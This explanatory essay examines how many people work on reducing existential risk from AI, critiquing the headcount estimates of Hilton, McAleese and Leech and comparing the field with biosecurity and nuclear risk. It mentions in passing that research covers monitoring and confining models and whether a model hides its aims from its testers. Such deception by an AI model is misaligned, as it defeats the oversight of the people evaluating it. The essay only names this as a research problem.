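# How many people work on existential risk from AI, and how the field compares with biosecurity and nuclear risk

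## What is being counted, and why the number matters

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, policy specialists and advocates work on reducing this risk, and over the past decade several people have tried to count them. Their estimates range from fewer than 100 people to a few thousand. Much of that range reflects the field's growth, but a good part comes from disagreement about whom to count. The disagreement gets worse when the AI figures are compared with those for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, because governments employ large staffs in both of those fields for purposes that only partly overlap with preventing the worst case.

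### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His definition, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*, covers outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for example in a world where AI systems permanently hold all the power. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves found the notion less clear than its frequent use suggests, and asked, among other things, whether to define the loss in terms of expected value or of potential. These distinctions probably matter little for counting people, because nobody classifies staff that finely.

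A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are the extreme end of this class, and usage of the term varies for less severe risks. Two researchers interviewed for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) reported that some people apply it to the Second World War or even to financial crises, while others reserve it for events that could kill a large portion of humanity or disrupt industrial civilisation. The lowest published threshold is somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths, and the highest is a quarter of the world's population.

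The distinction between the two terms matters because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted by Open Philanthropy. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the reverse. His reason was that killing everyone would also prevent all the history that might have followed. Anyone who accepts this will want to know how many people work on preventing human extinction from nuclear war, biology or AI, and the total staff of a nuclear security agency is a poor guide to that.

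### What the work consists of

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. *Loss of control*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists its main branches. Some researchers design training methods meant to give systems safe goals, or look for ways for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Others test models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside their neural networks (interpretability), or build tools to monitor and confine models in use. AI governance is research, policy work and advocacy on how companies and states develop, deploy and regulate AI. It includes work on auditing standards, liability law, controls on computing hardware and international treaties.

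Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful or useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they rate highly. 80,000 Hours includes this among the safety methods, but developers also use it to fine-tune most of their leading models. Anyone counting the field has to decide whether to include the engineers who maintain that training process.

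The field that works on biological risks is usually called biosecurity. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) uses the term to cover pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and "dual use" research, meaning biotechnology research that someone could also use to inflict great harm. People in the field watch for outbreaks, develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and try to uphold the treaty that bans biological weapons. Most of this work is useful in ordinary epidemics. Far fewer people work with global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) in mind, meaning those severe enough to damage civilisation worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic.

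People disagree about how much the ordinary work helps with the extreme case. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of AI risk, suggested that a lot of pandemic policy also bears on existential pandemics, whereas a lot of work on lesser AI harms has little to do with existential ones. If so, a count that leaves out the ordinary work would miss few relevant people in AI but many in biosecurity. But in January 2023 Hilton wrote that much of the wider work on AI safety and AI ethics seems relevant to existential risk, though he left it out of his count because he considered it indirect.

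Work on nuclear risk is older and happens largely inside governments. Diplomats negotiate limits on arsenals, inspectors check that civilian nuclear material isn't used for weapons, and military and laboratory staff guard warheads against theft, accident and unauthorised launch. Outside government, think tanks and universities study deterrence, proliferation and communication in a crisis. A few researchers study how survivors could feed themselves in a nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Counting the people who work on nuclear risk is awkward because the officer who keeps a missile force safe from accident also keeps it ready for use, an overlap that has no close parallel in biosecurity.

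### People, hours and supporting staff

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the amount of work one full-time person does, so two researchers who each spend half their working week on a problem count as one FTE. Direct work is aimed at the risk itself. Complementary roles, such as operations and management, support the people doing direct work.

Estimates differ on which work counts as direct and which as complementary. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated complementary roles separately and left out people who were still training for the field. In his 2022 profile, he said he would not count the time he spent writing it. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, defined non-technical safety research to include governance, policy and "meta-level work", and gave his own post as an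 example. Someone who estimates the size of the field is therefore part of it under McAleese's definition, but probably not under Hilton's.

Counts also differ in whom they include. A narrow count includes only people who work full-time on existential risk. An organisational count includes the staff of organisations devoted to that risk, and a broad count includes everyone whose work bears on it. For example, a university laboratory of ten people might have two who work only on AI safety in the existential sense, four who give it a quarter of their time, and four who work on something else.

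| Way of counting | People in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 2 |
| Full-time equivalents | 3 (two full-time people plus four quarters) |
| Broad | 6 |
| Organisational | 10 if the laboratory is devoted to AI safety, otherwise 0 |

With a hundred such laboratories, the field would have 200, 300 or 600 people depending on the counting method, or anywhere from none to 1,000 if counted by organisation. The amount of work done would be the same in every case. The organisational count varies most because it can depend on what a laboratory calls itself. It is also the easiest to produce, since organisations publish staff lists but rarely publish how staff divide their time. The figure of three FTE depends on knowing that the four part-timers each give a quarter of their time. If they give half, it becomes four. The person making the estimate usually has to guess that share.

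The organisational method works adequately for a field of small specialised non-profits, but badly when the work happens inside companies, ministries and university departments that exist for other reasons.

### Headcount, money and publications

Headcount is only one measure of a field, and the early literature more often used funding. In 2014, Open Philanthropy found a few small organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had about $1.1 million each. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for research on the risks from superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year. Hilton's 2022 profile gave a figure of about $50 million for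 2020, compared with billions spent on advancing AI capabilities.

Spending is a useful measure because organisations keep accounts, but it misses researchers paid from general university or company funds and overstates the size of work that needs expensive equipment. Budget labels can also mislead. Berger reported that the US government spent around $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, while he knew of only one American foundation then active in the area, at a fairly low level. Biosecurity therefore looked crowded or nearly empty depending on whether government money was counted. Berger thought the distinction might matter, because governments and philanthropists have different incentives and a small philanthropic budget might influence a much larger public one. Neither figure shows how much of the spending addressed catastrophes that could end civilisation.

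A headcount measures the work more directly, but it counts a first-year doctoral student and the head of a research group equally. Ignoring seniority is a serious omission in a young field. Hilton said a shortage of senior people able to mentor newcomers was one of the things holding AI safety back, and a rising headcount could hide that shortage or make it worse. The data are also poor. Hilton warned that the database behind his 2022 figure might omit some organisations, list some people twice and include others who had left.

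Publications are the easiest of these measures for an outsider to check, since anyone can rerun a search of titles and abstracts. But they reflect academic habits as much as effort. A treaty inspector or a lobbyist may publish nothing, companies keep some safety work internal, and much nuclear work is secret. A keyword search for AI safety will also return papers on topics such as the reliability of self-driving cars. In a comparison of AI with nuclear risk in particular, a count of papers would overstate the relative size of the field that publishes more.

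### How the size of a field became an argument

Interest in these numbers comes mostly from people deciding where to give money or what career to pursue. In May 2013 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that GiveWell choose between causes by asking how serious each problem was, what anyone could do about it, and which other funders and organisations were already working on it (GiveWell, 2013). These questions correspond to what people now call importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much better the world would be if work on the problem made progress, tractability is whether there are specific things to do that would bring that progress, and neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives.

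In December 2013, 80,000 Hours adapted the scheme for careers in *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, which called neglected causes "uncrowded" and explained the idea with malaria nets. The first nets go to the places with the most malaria. Later ones go to people at lower risk and do less good, and once almost everyone has a net, another is of no use. If research works similarly, a newcomer to a small field can take up a good project that nobody has started, while in a large field the best projects are already taken. 80,000 Hours therefore told readers to find out how many people already work on a cause. It added that a funder's figures would not suit someone choosing a career, because one person's dollar buys the same as another's but people bring different skills, so the best openings for money and for people will often differ.

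GiveWell was the first to apply the framework to a risk of this kind. Before Karnofsky described the framework, his colleague Alexander Berger had led a short investigation of near-Earth asteroid detection along the same lines. The earliest explicit scores for the whole category seem to be those in 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (January 2014), which rated global catastrophic risks 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness on a rough scale from 1 to 5. The direct evidence for the uncrowdedness score was that top foundations spent only 0.1 per cent of their resources on these risks. 80,000 Hours called the scores informed guesses and did not expect them to be robust.

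When Berger compared individual risks in June 2014, he put biosecurity first, geoengineering research second and AI third. He left nuclear weapons out of his leading group because he saw the area as more crowded, with philanthropic funding in the tens of millions of dollars a year. He was lukewarm about AI because most academic AI researchers did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems. Karnofsky disagreed in a note to Berger's article. He could find no well-resourced, full-time effort to prepare for major advances in AI, and he guessed that this reflected a real gap rather than "justified confidence that action is not needed now".

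Karnofsky's question applies to every headcount in this literature. A field may be small because society has overlooked it, or because informed people have looked and found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in 2013 that GiveWell had often examined a cause that looked uncrowded and found it much less promising up close. A low headcount is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't indicate how tractable the problem is.

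Headcounts became part of the argument as the advice turned towards careers. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, while others spent billions on making it more powerful. By then, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt had turned the three factors into a formula for the good done per extra person or dollar, so a headcount could be used directly in the calculation. 80,000 Hours still makes such comparisons now that the field is larger. It guesses that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, not all of them on systems that seek power, and points out that a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

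That comparison is between a broad count of one field and the staff of one organisation in another. It shows that AI risk is not a large field, but we can't use it to rank AI risk against biosecurity or nuclear risk. Readers of Hilton's 2023 post noticed the difficulty. One asked whether he would like the field to grow from his estimate of 400 people to 500 or to 500,000. Another asked him to add a similar estimate for at least one other cause, because the number was hard to interpret without it.

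## The 2022 estimate of 400 people

In December 2022 Hilton revised 80,000 Hours' estimate of the size of the field to about 400 full-time equivalents working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical AI safety research, and the rest did advocacy or research on strategy and governance. He estimated that another 800 or so people worked in complementary roles.

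Hilton spent about two days on the work and got to 400 by averaging three estimates. One started from the staff lists in an online database, another from Gavin Leech's attempt to include university researchers, and the last from the list of organisations that Stephen McAleese published that September. Hilton counted engineers and other staff as well as researchers if they seemed to work directly on the problem. He left out machine-learning engineers whose systems might help safety research but had some other main purpose. He also left out people working on great-power conflict, on institutional decision-making, or on building effective altruism, the movement from which much of the field grew.

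### Staff lists in AI Watch

Issa Rice started the website AI Watch in October 2017 to track people and organisations in AI safety. For each organisation, Hilton looked at how many staff and researchers the site listed, then judged how many full-time equivalents were working on existential risk. He arrived at 196 for technical work and 151 for governance and strategy.

The estimate depends heavily on that judgement, because the database is much looser than Hilton's definition. Rice has no firm criteria for including people, and a couple of blog posts can be enough. He includes office managers, and he includes all of an AI developer's employees when he can't tell which ones work on safety. Rice's tables from May 2023 list 326 people under OpenAI, including Elon Musk, and 178 under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. McAleese's figures for the same organisations in 2022 were 30 and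 10. The tables give no end date for 5,819 of their 7,982 positions, so they often don't show whether someone has left, and they still include Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018.

The database also had gaps. In November 2022 a commenter on McAleese's post, jskatt, could find no entries for Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI. McAleese put the total number of researchers at those four organisations at 26. Hilton knew that some errors raised the estimate and others lowered it, and he gave a 90 per cent interval of 76 to 536 people for technical work.

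The figure for complementary roles came from the same source and is much weaker. Hilton calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations with enough data, then used it to infer the number of support staff across the field. This gave a mean of 770, with an interval of 2 to 2,357. The lower bound is impossible, since AI Impacts, a small research group, alone listed two support staff on its website. It probably comes from treating the ratio as normally distributed, which allows values that imply almost no support staff. The figure of 800 is therefore little more than a guess that the field had more people in supporting jobs than in direct ones.

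### Counting academics

Leech, then a doctoral student, published *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* in July 2020. The core field was then tiny. Ninety-four people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical safety research, since late 2018, and Leech knew of 37 of them who worked on the subject full-time. By comparison, 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If even a small part of their research helped with long-term AI safety, counts of specialised organisations left out much of the relevant work.

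Some overlap clearly exists. A system that breaks when its input is noisy is both unsafe and less useful, so research on robustness serves both ends. Leech estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI research devoted to capabilities and S the share devoted to the safety of present systems. CS is the part of capabilities research that overlaps with that short-term safety work, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

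The result is proportional to SL, which appears in both terms and which nobody has measured. With invented values of 90 per cent for C, 5 per cent each for S and CS, and 10 per cent for SL, the relevant share is 0.95 per cent, or 855 people in a pool of 90,000. Leech also assumed that adjacent academic work was 80 per cent less effective than work aimed at the problem, which reduces 855 to 171. If SL were 2 per cent, the final figure would be 34, and if it were 30 per cent, it would be 513.

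The discount is just as uncertain. A commenter named Buck thought alignment needed people focused on it, and guessed that the specialised community did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. That would imply a discount well above 80 per cent. Another commenter, Vojta, could imagine research losing anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of its usefulness when its author doesn't have the risk in mind. Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better, but said headcount was easier. He thought the post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

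Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said that most problems receive some indirect help from neighbouring research, so counting it should lower AI's ranking only if AI receives more of it than other problems do. Adding sympathetic academics to the AI total while leaving virologists out of the biosecurity total would bias a comparison of the two fields.

Hilton changed Leech's proportions to fit his own definition and added academics outside computer science. This gave 580 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 100 in governance. The technical interval, 125 to 1,848, was the widest of the three. The 580 is 313 more than the technical figure he derived from McAleese's list. That difference is about a third of one per cent of the academics in Leech's pool, a share so small that it's hard to judge with much confidence.

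### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese estimated the number of researchers at each organisation, using staff pages where he could and otherwise asking employees, counting authors of safety papers or looking at LinkedIn. He got 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. Hilton recategorised a few organisations and used 267 and 81.

The largest technical entry is "Other", which covers 80 independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. They have no listed employer and make up nearly a third of the technical total. McAleese found them by checking by hand who had written six months of Alignment Forum posts. He did this because Thomas Kwa, a commenter, pointed out that an earlier version double-counted forum authors who already appeared under their employers. The next largest entries are the Center for Human-Compatible AI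 at Berkeley, with 25 people, and DeepMind and OpenAI, with 20 each. McAleese gave Anthropic 15 and marked the figure as low confidence.

Criticism led to more changes on the non-technical side. A commenter called Mauricio thought the original estimate of 93 should be about 55, because several of the listed institutes had few or no AI safety researchers. McAleese removed two organisations and lowered the figures for several others, but new entries largely offset these reductions. The two never agreed about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. McAleese kept its figure at 10 because of its large output on AI governance, while Mauricio had heard that well under 10 of its researchers focused on safety.

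McAleese got his range of 99 to 558 technical researchers by adding up the low estimates for each organisation, then the high ones. The true number could be at either end only if his estimates for every organisation were wrong in the same direction. The bigger risk is probably that he missed some organisations entirely, and he said the true figures could be higher for that reason.

### From three estimates to 400

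Hilton combined the three results with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) = ∛30,352,560 ≈ 312

governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) = ∛1,223,100 ≈ 107

The sum is 419 people, or roughly 400, and 74 per cent of them do technical work. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have given 458, because a single high estimate raises an ordinary average more. The geometric mean suits estimates that are as likely to be half the true value as double it.

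The last column of the table below shows how much the total of 419 would change if one technical figure rose from the bottom of its interval to the top and everything else stayed the same.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance FTE (90% interval) | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 330–540 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 290–570 |
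| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 340–500 |

The academic estimate has the most influence. Without it, the total would be about 340. It also accounts for most of the emphasis on technical work, since technical staff make up 85 per cent of the total adapted from Leech but only 56 per cent of the AI Watch total.

AI Watch and McAleese produce almost the same total, 347 and 348, but the agreement is partly luck, because they divide that total quite differently between technical and governance work. The methods also share errors, because they cover many of the same organisations and Hilton applied his own idea of direct work to all three. If they shared every error, the right way to combine their intervals would be to average the low ends and average the high ends, which gives about 150 to 1,080. Hilton's published range of 200 to 1,000 is only a little narrower, so it seems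 reasonable.

The estimate of 400 replaced an earlier estimate of 300. Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, had based the earlier figure on AI Watch alone after three or four hours' work, with an interval of 100 to 1,500 and about two thirds of the people in technical research. When he changed it on 19 December, he wrote that he hoped the new number was a better estimate and that it did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. The two figures therefore don't show that the field grew by a third in four months. Hilton also didn't think the difference mattered much for decisions, because the field is very small at either size.

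Other estimates from the period should be read with the same care. McAleese collected estimates of about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. Todd said in a 2022 Twitter thread that there were about 100, up from 30 in 2017. That October, he told McAleese that he had written the thread off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. He now put the number at 300, which he thought was more likely too high than too low. Some of the rise across these estimates is real growth, but much of it comes from people searching more thoroughly.

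Both of Hilton's totals are for 2022, and the article that gave them has since been replaced. Qureshi (2025) announced the new article in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*.

### McAleese's forecast

McAleese also estimated how fast the field was growing. No series of past headcounts existed, so he constructed one from founding dates, assuming that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero researchers in its founding year to its size in 2022. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded in 2016 and entered at 30 people, would have had 5 in 2017, 10 in 2018 and so on. He added up the headcounts for each year and fitted an exponential curve, which rose by 28 per cent a year from 2000. The number of organisations rose by 14 per cent a year.

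McAleese extended the curve from about 200 technical researchers in 2022 and got 1,000 by 2028. Elsewhere in the same post, he forecast growth from 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because the second implies growth of only 16 per cent a year, and at 28 per cent a field of 300 would pass 1,000 in 2027. The figure of 200 came from the fitted curve and the figure of 300 from his organisation-by-organisation count.

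A more basic weakness is that the model includes only organisations that still existed in 2022. Groups that had closed or given up safety research by then are missing from the earlier years, which makes the early field look smaller and the growth faster than they were. The straight-line assumption also hides any organisation that shrank. The 28 per cent is best read as a rough summary of how recently most of the groups had started, since six of the 18 entries dated from 2022 itself. The field did keep growing quickly, and McAleese's update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), put the total of technical and non-technical staff at about 1,100.

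McAleese then asked what a larger field would produce, using Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly researchers publish. If C people publish one article, about C/Xⁿ people publish X articles. With n at 2.3, the value that best fitted the Alignment Forum, 80 authors with one post would imply about 16 with two and 6 with three. Doubling C doubles the total number of posts, but only because C multiplies every term in the formula, so this isn't evidence that newcomers will be as productive as existing researchers. He added that more posts would speed up progress only if researchers could divide the problems among themselves. In a later comment, he used a related rule, Price's law, to suggest that 20 of the 400 people might be making half the contributions.

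### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an academic whose research group McAleese lists with seven people, objected to the way Hilton presented his number. He commented on the post that playing up how few people work "directly" on existential risk was somewhat likely to be counterproductive. He thought it encourages an us-versus-them attitude and implies that AI researchers who are becoming worried on their own don't count. He also doubted that anyone knew which work reduced the risk most, and attributed what consensus there was partly to the community's insularity. He wanted the community to work out more clearly which research helps and to seek agreement on it from people outside.

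Those complaints are mostly about tone and strategy, and even an accurate count could put people off. But Krueger also said that the framing discounts many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people Hilton included. If that is right, the estimate is too low. Two people might publish much the same paper on robustness, and under Hilton's rules, only the one whose work seemed related to existential risk would count.

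The best argument for Hilton's approach is the one Buck made against Leech in 2020, that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with the core problems. This is plausible for questions that arise only with very capable systems, such as whether a model is hiding its aims from the people testing it. It is much less plausible for general methods of interpreting or stress-testing a network, because a useful result can help with the core problems even if the researcher had another goal.

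Hilton tried to allow for such disagreements by making his interval cover a range of plausible definitions, but it may not be wide enough for this one. With the invented shares used above to illustrate Leech's formula, giving adjacent academics full weight would raise their contribution from 171 to 855. Adding the roughly 340 people from the other two methods would bring the total to nearly 1,200.

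## The 2025 count of 1,100 people in named organisations

The best count that an outsider can check row by row is McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, which comes to about 1,100 full-time equivalents. The most recent estimates of the whole field come from 80,000 Hours. In February 2026, Qureshi wrote in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that only a few thousand people were focused on the most important challenges from AI. The current version of 80,000 Hours' profile on loss of control gives the same rough figure. Both estimates are judgements, and neither lists the people included.

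McAleese's first version counted 645 FTE at 70 technical organisations, including 620 at organisations that still existed, and 489 FTE at 45 non-technical organisations. After readers found mistakes, he lowered the technical figure to 629 (604 at active organisations) and raised the non-technical one to 500 at 49 organisations, which reduced the total by five.

### How McAleese built the list

He looked for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, Google's web research tool, and then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gave him further data. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn, and each organisation's published research, including who had worked on it. Where only some of the staff worked on safety, he guessed the fraction. He called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess based on this information".

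Of the 66 active technical organisations in the corrected table, 38 have five people or fewer. The six largest account for just over a third of the people at these 66: the UK government's AI Security Institute (50); the AI developer Anthropic (40); METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities (31); Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each); and Goodfire, an interpretability company (29).

The table lists 122 people under interpretability and 100 under testing models, all 100 of them at three organisations. These figures are rough because McAleese gave each organisation a single label. For example, he put all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability.

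Government staff are the clearest case of real growth. The AI Security Institute has 75 people across the two tables, the European AI Office has 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. None of these bodies existed when McAleese made his 2022 count, so a more thorough search can't explain the 135 additional people. They may not all work on existential risk, since the European AI Office also enforces rules about much more ordinary harms.

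### How fast the field grew

McAleese plotted the numbers of active organisations and staff for each year from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve best fitted the technical side, with organisations growing by 24 per cent a year and FTE by 21 per cent. He fitted a straight line to the non-technical side and described it as growth of about 30 per cent a year. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger, and the 30 per cent can only be some kind of average.

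The two totals suggest faster growth, at 40 per cent a year, from 400 people to 1,100 in three years. On the rounded figures, technical staff grew from 300 to 600, or 26 per cent a year, and non-technical staff from 100 to 500, or 71 per cent a year.

The fitted curve grows more slowly partly because McAleese assumed that each organisation had its present size in every year since its founding, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. Inflating the early years makes later growth look slower than it was. The chart shows about 50 people in 2015, but a reader named Daniel, who was around then, thought at most 30 people worldwide were doing what he would call research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that the chart's figure was too high.

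Calculating the field's 2022 headcount from the corrected technical table shows that the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

| Source of the 2022 technical figure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 table, every organisation at its present size since founding | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 300 | 604 | 26% |
| McAleese's 2022 count, without independents and trainees | 197 | 604 | 45% |
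| 2025 table, every organisation growing in a straight line from zero | about 130 | 604 | about 66% |

The two middle rows deserve more weight because they use McAleese's 2022 count, which was made at the time rather than reconstructed later. They differ because the 2025 list has no equivalent of the 80 people under "Other" in 2022. Leaving those people out gives growth of 45 per cent. That figure also overstates growth, because the 2025 search was wider and probably picked up organisations that McAleese had missed in 2022.

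The wider search probably had an even larger effect on the non-technical side. In the printed table, which lists the original 45 organisations, 195 of the 489 non-technical people work at organisations that started in 2023 or later. The other 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted only 86 non-technical people. Some of these organisations grew, but he had previously given others a lower count or left them out. His figure for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology went from 10 to 20, and the 2025 list includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society much more broadly.

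A more cautious estimate keeps the older organisations at their 2022 size and adds only the new ones. That gives about 280 non-technical people in 2025 and, after removing three technical groups that had closed, about 495 technical people. Together, these totals imply growth of 29 per cent a year. This estimate is low because it ignores any growth at older organisations, and by McAleese's own figures Anthropic grew from 15 safety researchers to 40. The true rate for the whole field is probably between 29 and 40 per cent.

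Governance has grown faster than technical research by either method, though one reader drew the opposite conclusion from McAleese's charts. McAleese also found that the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar had risen from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. Anyone can add that label to their profile, so some of the increase must come from the term becoming popular.

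McAleese used the new data to check his 2022 model, which had predicted 484 technical FTE in 2025, about 20 per cent below the 604 he found. He called 604 the "true value", but it is another estimate, made with a longer list, so this is a weak test. The model's growth rate did better than its starting point. If McAleese had applied the 28 per cent a year to his direct count of 300 instead of the curve's 200, he would have predicted about 630.

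Another reader thought the latest points looked more like an S-curve, with growth levelling off. McAleese replied that it was only September and the data didn't yet include every organisation that would start in 2025. That explains the last point but doesn't settle whether growth was levelling off. His table lists 14 technical organisations that started in 2022, 10 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 5 in the first part of 2025. That rate is fairly steady, whereas exponential growth would require more new organisations each year. Staff numbers could still grow exponentially if existing organisations keep hiring.

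### Errors in the table

Readers challenged several entries, some of them about their own employers.

| Entry | FTE listed | Reader's information | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 10 and 40, in separate rows | Same organisation twice | 20 too high, since corrected |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | About 18 | 8 too low |
| Google DeepMind, technical | 30 | More than 40 | At least 10 too low |
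| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 | About a quarter relevant | About 19 too high |

The reader who noticed that Apart Research had two rows wondered whether one was for core staff and the other for volunteers at its hackathons. McAleese said the duplication was a mistake and replaced both rows with a single row of 30. The technical total fell by only 16 because the original rows had added up to 649, not the 645 he had stated.

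A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI supplied its figure of 18 and called the listed number a major undercount. Another reader, a member of the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, said that his centre covers a very broad range of topics in AI ethics, governance and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced systems. He expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction for every organisation, had perhaps sometimes guessed too high, and could lower the Cambridge figure.

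The three errors still in the table almost cancel out. The omissions are more serious because they all lower the total. China is the most obvious gap. The technical table has one Chinese entry, a group of ten at Peking University. The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. The non-technical table covers China better, listing Concordia AI and two other organisations with China or Beijing in their names. McAleese asked readers to send him any organisations he had missed. Another reader thought there were dozens, and McAleese said he would work on adding the ones that reader had listed.

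Independent researchers are nearly absent too. Only Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy have their own rows. McAleese said he might add an "other" category. Safety staff at AI companies are also hard to count from outside. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

The technical table, however, includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work. Hilton would probably have put many of these people under complementary roles. Moving them would lower the technical figure to about 556 without changing the amount of research done.

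The most important objection came from the member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who said the post estimated how many people work at AI safety organisations. Many others, especially in universities, do safety research at places that don't use the label, some of them more or less full-time. He expected this omission to matter more than the opposite error of counting staff at safety organisations who work on something else. McAleese agreed that he was using the organisations as a proxy for the field. His example of someone the count would miss was a researcher who studies language models and divides their time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods.

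One reader used McAleese's revisions to estimate the undercount. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new data show more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had already been working on safety for years, the present figure is probably also 50 to 100 per cent too low.

But the revision for 2016 comes from the new assumption about organisation size. The ten technical entries dated 2016 or earlier have 108 people at their present size. If each had instead grown in a straight line from its founding, as McAleese assumed in 2022, they would have had only about 25 to 35 people in 2016. The longer list therefore did not raise the old estimate. McAleese may well be undercounting by 50 per cent or more, but this revision is not evidence of that.

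### From 1,100 to a few thousand

80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be too low, for the same reason McAleese's critic gave. Its own estimate of a "few thousand" also covers more than loss of control. Qureshi's examples include a dangerous group using AI to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else. Some of the people counted in that estimate wouldn't appear even in a perfect version of McAleese's list.

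Todd gave a similar figure for the number of people working on a narrower subject, misalignment, which is the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. He was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on knowing the organisations in the field, and thought that many of the other key risks received less attention. He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, but had not published them.

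Todd's answer is mainly useful for ruling out a field of 10,000 or more people. Its lower end is consistent with McAleese's count. Todd has a long connection with 80,000 Hours, so his answer isn't independent of its estimate.

Growth since the count explains part of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand. If the field kept growing at 29 to 40 per cent a year, McAleese's total would reach about 1,500 to 1,700 by the end of 2026. Small organisations that he overlooked can't plausibly account for the rest, because if each had five people, he would have to have missed around 280 of them for the true figure to be 3,000. If a few thousand people do work in the field, most of those missing from his count must be in universities, companies and government departments.

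Publication figures give some support to this. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares where researchers publish work on AI safety and on racial harm, found 1,282 safety papers among those accepted in 2025 at the conferences it covered. If each paper took one working year in total, which is an invented figure, the papers would represent more than twice the yearly work of the 604 technical staff on McAleese's list. At half a year per paper, the two would be about equal. Even then, it is hard to see how those staff could have produced most of this literature, because many of them test models or run training programmes and publish little. A safety paper need not concern existential risk, though, so we can't simply add its authors to the total.

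Readers also argued about whether a field of this size was large enough. One compared it with employment in climate and energy, which is far larger. McAleese preferred to compare it with technical projects that had a specific goal, such as the Human Genome Project (about 3,000 researchers) and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (about 2,000). He got these figures from ChatGPT with web search. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The reader accepted that this might be enough, but thought it much worse to assign too few people than too many.

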